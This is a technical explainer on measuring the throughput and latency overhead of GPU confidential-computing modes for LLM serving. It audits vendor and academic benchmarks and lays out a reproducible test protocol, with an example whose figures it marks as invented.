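A seller can also benefit from reporting a high overhead. A large loss on ordinary software may give customers a reason to pay a specialist. Tinfoil, for example, is modifying vLLM to reduce the overhead. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) lists the losses on Blackwell, then presents the company's platform as the place to deal with them. Since a seller could benefit from either a high or a low figure, knowing that a tester is a seller doesn't tell us which way to correct the result.

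The effect of commercial interest is easier to see in what companies choose to test and promote. For example, NVIDIA's cell in the table's column for unpatched frameworks is empty because NVIDIA published no figure for the performance a customer gets after downloading one.

### How the same data acquire different headlines

Phala's post about the 13–27% losses opens with matrix multiplication, which ran at 99.8% of its unprotected speed. That figure is correct, and the post's title is accurate for matrix multiplication alone. Further down, the post accurately reports the serving losses, including a 131% increase in TTFT when the server had to fetch saved work from CPU memory. But the title alone would give a customer the opposite impression from the paper's abstract.

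On its research page, Phala summarizes the findings of Yin and Wang as a reduction in throughput loss from 13–27% to single digits. The worker-thread patch reduced the loss to single digits for one model with 512 concurrent requests, but not with 128.

Phala makes the most favorable headline claim, "up to 99% efficiency" on H100 and H200 GPUs, in its customer documentation, and bases it on the oldest data, from the 2024 study. Three of that study's twelve main throughput comparisons showed losses above 7%, all on the H200, and the largest was 8.84%. The results near 99% came from a 70-billion-parameter model that ran very slowly even without protection.

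NVIDIA's product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, also repeats the "up to 98%" figure without the table. On the same page, NVIDIA promises that customers can move any model into a TEE without changing code. That may be true of the customer's own program, but NVIDIA's test used two patches to the software underneath it. The page's FAQ, however, warns that results depend on the workload, platform and configuration.

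An "up to" figure describes the best case, but a buyer usually needs the worst result for a workload like their own. It is safer to trace a percentage back to a table of measurements, and to treat it as advertising if there is no table.

### What vendor tests are good for

A vendor such as NVIDIA can keep a server for as long as it needs and ask the engineers who designed it about strange results, while outsiders often get new hardware late and have to return it early. Yin and Wang, for example, lost access to the B300 before they could repeat their most promising repair, and a bug in the host's NVLink management software prevented their eight-GPU tests.

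Vendors also know more about their own products than outsiders do. Verma and Drean wrote that only NVIDIA could say definitively why pinned memory was so slow in CC mode. NVIDIA also knew to replace the unreliable event timers in the autotuner, which an outsider might have missed. A vendor's result is therefore good evidence of the speed that a well-configured server can reach.

A vendor's benchmark is weaker evidence of what most customers will get, because the vendor also chooses the workload. NVIDIA calls its test conditions representative of real enterprise use, but they include no answers shorter than 1,024 tokens and no case with fewer than four concurrent requests. Both omissions could matter. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that the loss roughly doubled, to 14.4%, when answers shrank from 1,024 to 256 tokens, even with patched software. A service that sorts emails or extracts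 names from documents would normally give answers much shorter than 256 tokens. NVIDIA also didn't test speculative decoding or model loading, both of which can be much slower in CC mode.

NVIDIA may have chosen these conditions because they are common in benchmarks, not to hide anything. Either way, customers whose models produce short answers still have no NVIDIA figure to use.

### Does Confidential.ai confirm NVIDIA's result?

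Asad and Grunseid report an overhead of about 1 to 3% on a well-configured server and write that NVIDIA reports the same result "independently". The two tests had separate authors, machines and GPU models, but both used driver 595.71.05 and SGLang with NVIDIA's changes for CC mode, including the worker thread for token copies and the new autotuner timer.

The agreement shows that these changes work outside NVIDIA's laboratory, and it makes the low figures less likely to be the result of a mistake in one company's test setup. It isn't evidence about software without the changes. Asad and Grunseid's own tests of unpatched frameworks are more informative about that, and they showed losses more than ten times as large.

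Their headline also describes different workloads from NVIDIA's. The 3% figure comes from MiniMax-M2.7 with 2,048-token answers, twice the length NVIDIA used. The under-1% figure comes from a 72-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

Both groups tested the 8-bit version of Qwen 3.5 397B, so these results can be compared more directly. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 32 concurrent requests, NVIDIA measured a throughput loss of 1.0%, while Asad and Grunseid measured 8.3%. Asad and Grunseid had turned off two of SGLang's optimizations, and the model's answers in their test had only 256 tokens.

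Answer length could account for much of the gap. With 256-token answers, CC mode reduced throughput from 681.8 to 625.1 tokens per second, which adds about 34 milliseconds of server time per request. If this delay stayed the same for a 1,024-token answer, which would need at most four times as much server time, the loss would be at least 2.2%. Noise could explain the remaining difference from NVIDIA's 1.0%, since single runs in the same paper varied by about two percentage points. But 2.2% is a minimum, so a loss of 5% would also be consistent with the calculation. The two results are compatible, but neither confirms the other to within a few percentage points.

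Verma and Drean tested the same GPU type and driver as NVIDIA and also found an overhead as low as 1% with software that NVIDIA had adapted. All three groups' results therefore support the claim that adapted software can reduce the loss to a few percent, but they all depend on NVIDIA's engineering. A stronger test would come from a group that sells no TEE service and repeats NVIDIA's exact configuration. NVIDIA would first have to publish its launch commands.

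### An audit of the company tests

The table compares what each company disclosed. "Worst result" is the largest loss or delay during steady serving that the testers published. The table includes it because publishing unwelcome results is one sign of a fair test.

| Test | Same hardware in both arms? | Software versions | Repeats | Raw data and code | Funding or hardware | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
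| NVIDIA, 2026 | Other variables "held constant"; same machine not stated | Detailed, with patch numbers | None reported | Percentages only; patches public | Its own product | 7.5% throughput loss; TPOT up 8.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Switched CC mode on the same GPUs | Driver, CUDA and exact vLLM revision | None reported | Average speeds; public benchmark program | Grants from io.net and IOG Foundation; hardware from Engage Stack | 8.93% throughput loss; TTFT up 25.6% |
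| Yin and Wang | Same physical GPU for the H200; same guest image for the B300 | Driver given, but vLLM only as "latest" on the B300 | Single runs on the B300 | Repository with raw results or notes for each headline number | Servers lent by Supermicro | 2.42-fold slowdown with one request at a time |
| Verma and Drean | Same GPU configuration; same machine not stated | Detailed, including an SGLang revision | Mostly one run per point | Some absolute speeds; names of training recipes | Not stated | TPOT up 118% |
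| Asad and Grunseid | Same host, disks and GPUs | Detailed, without OpenSSL or NCCL | Five per arm at one workload | Absolute speeds; no raw data | Not stated | 38.9% loss with CUDA graphs, 48% without |
| Wang and colleagues | Same class of cloud machine | System image only; serving framework not named | Three in the closed-loop test | Averages and medians; no raw data | Google Cloud machine; no funder named | 17.5% throughput loss; median TTFT up 29.7% |

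Wang and colleagues have no TEE to sell, but they disclose less about the software they used than the other testers do. They don't name the framework that served their models, although frameworks can differ by tens of percentage points in CC mode. Their result is a fair warning to someone renting the same Google Cloud machine, but another tester couldn't reproduce it from the paper or tell whether a patch would help.

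Asad and Grunseid have the tightest control over hardware and the most repeats, but they repeated only the workload behind their headline figure of 3%. Their worst case, 14.4% for short answers, comes from a single pass. The 3% is therefore better established, although the 14.4% matters more to a customer whose workload produces short answers.

Yin and Wang's results are the easiest for outsiders to check. They published their patches and linked each headline number to a raw result or a research note. Their paper also gives enough figures to show that the "92%" on Phala's research page overstates the recovery. NVIDIA could make its test nearly as easy to check by publishing the absolute speeds, the TTFT results and the two launch commands.

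## A protocol for a fair and reproducible comparison

A tester should write down the main decisions before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to settle on the metric, workload or excluded runs that give the most welcome figure. The procedure has nine steps:

1. State the question, the metric and the formula. A company deciding how many GPUs to buy needs throughput at full load, with the unprotected throughput as the denominator.
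2. Define the arms, and list everything that differs between the ones to be compared.
3. Verify the protection by attestation at every boot, and save the signed reports.
4. Update the software, then freeze every version until the last run.
5. Select workloads that cover the service's traffic, and send the same requests to every arm.
6. Find each arm's saturation point.
7. Reboot before every run, and randomize the order of the arms within each round.
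8. Calculate the overhead and its confidence interval separately for each workload.
9. Publish the results with everything another tester needs to repeat them.

Every arm of the comparison should use the same host tuning, such as pinning virtual CPUs to physical ones. Sebastian, Gao and Chen (2024), in *Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (Intel® TDX) Performance Analysis Reference Documentation*, note that most of their advice concerns KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and so also applies to ordinary VMs.

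For attestation, NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists what a verifier must validate: evidence about the CPU, GPU, VM and firmware, along with a nonce. The nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier supplies, and its presence in the signed report shows that the report is not an old copy. The tester should also confirm that the GPU is in CC-On mode and that the VM's debug bit is off.

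Testers update the firmware before freezing versions because old firmware can be very slow. De Murtas, D'Elia and colleagues, in *CONFBENCH* (2025), saw consistently high TDX overhead with no clear cause until Intel released a firmware upgrade, which made programs run up to 10 times faster.

The tester also needs a rule for when to discard a run, such as after a failed attestation or a power cut. A crash that happens only in the protected arm belongs in the results.

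### A test plan for one model on one GPU

Suppose a company wants to know how much performance it would lose by serving Qwen3-8B, with 16-bit weights, from one protected B200. It controls the whole server, which has Intel CPUs with TDX, and plans to use SGLang. Asad and Grunseid published throughputs for this model only on unpatched SGLang, so the company's test would also show how much the patches for CC mode help on the same model.

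The VM can be ordinary or confidential, and the GPU can have CC on or off. Only three of the four combinations are possible, because CC mode doesn't work in an ordinary VM. A confidential VM with CC off is the least tested, so the tester should check early that the driver loads and the model runs. If either fails, the rest of the plan still works, but the tester can't separate the CPU's share of the overhead from the GPU's.

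| Arm | VM | CC mode on the GPU | SGLang settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default | Ordinary | Off | As shipped |
| Confidential VM only | TDX | Off | As shipped |
| Protected, default | TDX | On | As shipped |
| Ordinary, best | Ordinary | Off | Fastest in the pilot test |
| Protected, best | TDX | On | Fastest in the pilot test |

The two default arms give the overhead at matched settings, and the two best arms give the overhead at best settings.

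To find the best settings, the tester first runs a pilot test of SGLang as shipped, SGLang with overlap scheduling off, and the patched version, each with full protection and with none. The tester then picks the setup with the highest throughput under each condition and measures it again in the main test, because the fastest of several noisy results is usually fastest partly by luck.

The tester also uses the pilot to find the concurrency at which each arm saturates. With prompts and answers of about 1,024 tokens each, the tester raises concurrency from 1 to 256, doubling it at each step, and continues to 512 if throughput is still rising. The main test then uses the lowest concurrency at which every arm has saturated.

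| Workload | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 128 | 256 | 1 request at a time |
| Short answers | 1,024 | 128 | 64 requests at once |
| Long documents | 8,192 | 256 | 16 requests at once |
| Expected mix, full load | About 1,024 | About 1,024 | Saturation, from the pilot |
| Expected mix, moderate load | About 1,024 | About 1,024 | 50% of the slowest arm's peak request rate |
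| Expected mix, heavy load | About 1,024 | About 1,024 | 80% of the slowest arm's peak request rate |

A company with traffic logs should use them to sample the lengths in the expected mix. The load generator runs on a second machine and makes the model generate each answer to its planned length, so that every arm produces the same number of tokens. It should also measure time to first token (TTFT) at the same place for every arm. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft standard, includes network transmission, authentication and queueing in TTFT as well as prefill, so a client and a server can record different values for the same request.

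In the matched arms, the tester should set the KV cache size in tokens, because serving frameworks usually size the cache as a share of available memory, and Asad and Grunseid found that CC mode reserves 700 MB of a B200's memory. Changing one setting can also change another. When Asad and Grunseid extended CUDA graphs to prefill for Nemotron, SGLang automatically replaced one library of GPU functions. Comparing the arms' start-up logs would reveal such a switch.

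Before each run, the tester can check the GPU with a short control test that times a fixed chain of matrix multiplications in one CUDA graph. The time should be almost the same in every arm, so a difference of more than about 1% suggests a problem with the machine. The tester should also run a small accuracy test in each arm, since a patch or a different GPU function could produce answers faster but make them less accurate.

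### Repeats and machine time

The plan has eight rounds, and each round runs all five arms once in random order. By the sample-size formula, eight runs per arm can detect a difference of about 1.4% if the standard deviation between runs is 1%, or 2.8% if it is 2%. The pilot tests each configuration on two boots, which gives a first estimate of this standard deviation. If it is higher than expected, the tester should add rounds before calculating any overheads.

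| Part of the test | Time for each boot | Boots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 10 minutes to start, 4 to warm up, 3 at each of nine concurrency levels | 41 minutes | 14 | 9.6 hours |
| Main test: 10 minutes to start, 4 to warm up, 6 for each of six workloads | 50 minutes | 40 | 33.3 hours |
| Allowance of one fifth for failed runs | | | 8.6 hours |
| Total | | | 51.5 hours |

The 14 boots in the pilot cover three candidate settings with full protection, the same three with no protection, and the default settings in the confidential VM with CC off. In the main test, each workload runs for one minute to settle and is then measured for five minutes. Asad and Grunseid measured 11,137 tokens per second with CC off and 64 concurrent requests. At that rate, five minutes produces about 3,300 answers of 1,024 tokens, enough for a rough 99th percentile in each run. The one-user workload produces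 only a few hundred answers per run, so measuring its slowest requests requires pooling results across the eight rounds.

### From measurements to a short report

All the results in this example are invented. Suppose the expected mix at full load gave these average throughputs:

| Arm | Tokens/s (invented) | Time per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default | 12,000 | 83.3 ms |
| Confidential VM only | 11,760 | 85.0 ms |
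| Protected, default | 8,400 | 119.0 ms |
| Ordinary, best | 12,100 | 82.6 ms |
| Protected, best | 11,495 | 87.0 ms |

At matched settings, the throughput loss is 1 − 8,400/12,000, or 30.0%. At best settings, it is 1 − 11,495/12,100, or 5.0%.

The tester separates the causes by subtracting times, because percentage losses with different denominators can't be added together. At default settings, the confidential VM adds 1.7 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens, and the GPU's protection adds another 34.0. Tuning then cuts the protected server's time by 32.0 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens.

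| Workload | Loss at matched settings (invented) | Loss at best settings (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 38% | 4% |
| Short answers | 33% | 9% |
| Long documents | 12% | 3% |
| Expected mix, full load | 30% | 5% |

With a standard deviation of 1% in each arm, the short report could read:

> **The figures in this example are invented.** Running Qwen3-8B on one B200 in a TDX VM with CC mode on, instead of an ordinary VM with CC mode off, reduced throughput by 3–9% across four workloads when each arm used its best settings. With SGLang's default settings in both arms, the loss was 12–38%. For the expected mix at full load, the loss was 5.0% ± 1.0 points with the best settings and 30.0% ± 0.8 points with the defaults (95% confidence, eight boots per arm). At the heavy fixed rate, 99th-percentile TTFT rose from 310 to 350 milliseconds with the best settings. Starting the server took 40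 seconds longer.

A buyer who expects this mix would need about 5.3% more GPUs with the patched software, and about 43% more without it.

### A disclosure sheet

The sheet below lists what a tester should publish. A reader can also use it to check someone else's claim.

| The tester publishes | The reader rejects or narrows the claim if |
|---|---|
| Metric, formula, and absolute results for each arm | There is only a percentage, or it has no stated denominator |
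| VM type, GPU mode and physical host of each arm | It is unclear what protection the baseline left on |
| CPU and GPU attestation reports from each boot | Nothing confirms that protection was on, the GPU was in DevTools mode, or the VM allowed debugging |
| Versions of the firmware, kernels, driver, libraries and framework, with commit hashes and image digests | The framework has no name, or its version is "latest" |
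| Launch commands, start-up logs, and every setting tried in each arm | The tester tuned only one arm |
| SWIOTLB size, kind of CPU memory, and KV cache size | The claim concerns loading or copying, and these are missing |
| Model revision, number format, number of GPUs and parallelism | The claim covers models or GPU counts that nobody tested |
| Prompt and answer lengths, concurrency or request rate, and random seeds | The reader's own traffic looks very different |
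| Saturation point, and requests sent and completed per second | A throughput claim comes from a server with spare capacity, or a latency claim from an overloaded one |
| TTFT and TPOT at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles | The claim is about users' delays but gives only throughput |
| Number of boots, their order, excluded runs and confidence intervals | The claimed difference is smaller than the noise |
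| Accuracy scores for each arm | The faster server may give worse answers |
| Boot, attestation and model loading times in seconds | The service often restarts or swaps models |
| Funders, hardware lenders and products on sale | An interested party left out workloads where a large loss is likely |

The first three rows matter most. If a claim fails any of them, the reader can't tell what the figure compares, even if the claim passes all the later rows. If it fails only a later row, the result is usually still valid for a narrower case.

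### What ConfBench supplies

ConfBench automates part of this procedure for CPUs. A user uploads a program to a gateway on a separate machine and chooses a confidential or an ordinary VM. The gateway forwards the program to a host with TDX or SEV-SNP, or to a simulator of CCA, Arm's version of a confidential VM. Each host has both a confidential and an ordinary VM, with the same file locations and libraries. ConfBench returns the running time and readings from the Linux tool `perf`, such as instruction and cache-miss counts.

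De Murtas and colleagues used it for image classification, database tests, UnixBench (a suite of operating system tests) and 25 small functions in seven language environments. They ran each function 10 times in each VM and compared the average times. On real hardware, image classification ran at close to normal speed, while the two VMs' UnixBench scores differed by a factor of 1.14 with TDX and 1.23 with SEV-SNP. Some functions ran faster in the confidential VM, including a JavaScript memory test that took 0.58 times as long with TDX. They investigated some of these cases and found more cache hits in the confidential VM.

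None of these tests used a GPU. ConfBench can keep both of its VMs on one host and choose between them, but a single GPU can serve only one VM at a time and must be reset before it changes mode. For the B200 plan, a tester would have to add the mode switch, the attestation check and a load generator that measures TTFT and TPOT. The tester could keep ConfBench's overall design and its practice of publishing the code, scripts and data, which are in Zenodo, a public research archive.

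### MLPerf and confidential computing

MLPerf is a family of AI speed benchmarks from MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 organizations. It has realistic workloads and outside review, which most overhead tests lack. But its rules are for comparing whole systems and don't require submitters to run the same system with and without protection.

MLPerf Inference is the older benchmark for serving models. As of May 2024, MLCommons required a system description with fields such as processor, memory, GPU, framework and operating system. No field recorded whether the VM was confidential or the GPU had CC on, so a submitter could mention this only in free-text notes. The benchmark had reached version 6.1 by September 2026, so later rules may differ.

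A protected submission is probably allowed. Broadcom published version 5.1 results from H200s in virtual machines, so submissions can run in a VM. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the "available" category covers systems whose components customers can buy or rent. GPUs with CC mode now meet that condition.

Two other rules affect anyone using MLPerf to measure overhead. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* forbid comparing MLPerf results with results from outside MLPerf, so testers can't use a published score as the baseline for their own protected run. The 2024 rules also let reviewers waive problems that change performance by less than 2% in total. That tolerance is sensible for comparing rival systems, but it is as large as the entire overhead of some well-tuned protected servers.

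The review partly addresses the problem of testers who have a stake in the results. Submitters sit on the review committee and examine one another's results, which the rules describe as a balance of interests. A company that overstated its speed would need its competitors to accept the figure.

The newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, suits TEEs better. MLCommons (2026) describes a separate client that sends requests to the server's web address, so a tester could point it at a protected server and then at an unprotected one. The MLCommons submission checker requires 7 to 32 measured points across four load ranges, a minimum duration for each point, and an accuracy score that meets the target. It also checks that completed and failed requests add up to the number sent.

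The checker's published list has no test for confidential computing. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, each result links to a description of the system's hardware and software, where a submitter could mention that the system ran in a TEE. But a tester can't confirm this from a web address alone, so they would have to save the attestation reports separately.

Endpoints also leaves gaps in the measurement. The checker accepts only loads with a fixed number of concurrent requests, so the tester needs another tool for fixed-rate tests. Submitters may also tune parallelism and batch settings separately for each point. Comparing a protected curve with an unprotected one would therefore show only the overhead at the best settings, and even that only if the submitter had tuned both equally hard.

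No company appears to have announced an MLPerf result with CC on, though an unlabeled one could exist under either benchmark. When NVIDIA (2026) described its November results on Endpoints, its footnote gave the concurrency, TTFT, throughput, power and review status of each run, but not the GPU's CC mode. A required field with the values "on", "off" and "not supported" would let readers find protected results and tell them apart from ordinary ones.

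### What artifact review checks

Many computer science conferences offer artifact review, in which volunteers examine the code and data behind an accepted paper. The Association for Computing Machinery, which runs many of these conferences, awards separate badges for artifacts in a public archive, artifacts that reviewers could run, and results that another team reproduced.

A reproducibility review can catch missing scripts, undocumented steps and results that can't be reproduced. It is less likely to catch an unfair baseline, because a script that runs the same slow baseline every time will pass. Reviewers also need the right hardware. If they borrow the machine used for the original measurements, any fault in it affects their results too.

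The configuration table that often accompanies an artifact can also omit a setting that reproduction depends on. *Analyzing and Addressing Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Jog, 2025), a slide deck, includes a table for the H100 study by Yang and colleagues and links to public code. The table lists the processor, operating system, hypervisor, TDX tools, GPU, CUDA version and driver. It omits the GPU's mode, which was DevTools, so someone who rebuilt the system from the table alone would probably choose CC-On and find that the performance counters didn't work.

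### Testing on rented machines

A cloud customer controls the software inside the VM, but the provider controls the firmware, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the GPU's mode. The customer usually has to choose between a confidential machine type and an ordinary one. Switching between them changes the VM's protection and the GPU's mode together, so the customer can't run the arm that has a confidential VM but leaves the GPU's confidential mode off. The switch may also change the physical server.

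The tester can reduce these problems but not remove them:

- Match the processor model, the number of virtual CPUs, the memory and the region, and run the matrix control test on every machine.
- Rent at least five machines of each type, and count each machine as one run however many tests it completes.
- Alternate between the two types over several days, so that busy hours and provider updates affect both.
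- Save the attestation reports, which can reveal a firmware change on the confidential machines. An ordinary machine usually offers no equivalent evidence about its host.

Even with these precautions, the tester can't see how the provider placed the VM's processors and memory, and the provider can change the host software at any time. The published result should include the machine types, the region and the dates, because a test repeated a month later may run on a different system under the same name.

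The customer of a hosted model controls even less. MLPerf Endpoints can measure such a service through its web address, but two services may use different GPUs, batch sizes or numbers of customers per server, so the difference in speed between a confidential service and an ordinary one cannot be taken as the TEE's overhead.

A comparison of rented machines shows how much throughput a customer gives up by choosing the confidential type. Dividing each machine's tokens per hour by its hourly price gives the tokens per dollar. To find out how much of the loss comes from TDX and how much from the GPU's confidential mode, however, the tester needs a provider that will switch the two settings separately, or their own server.
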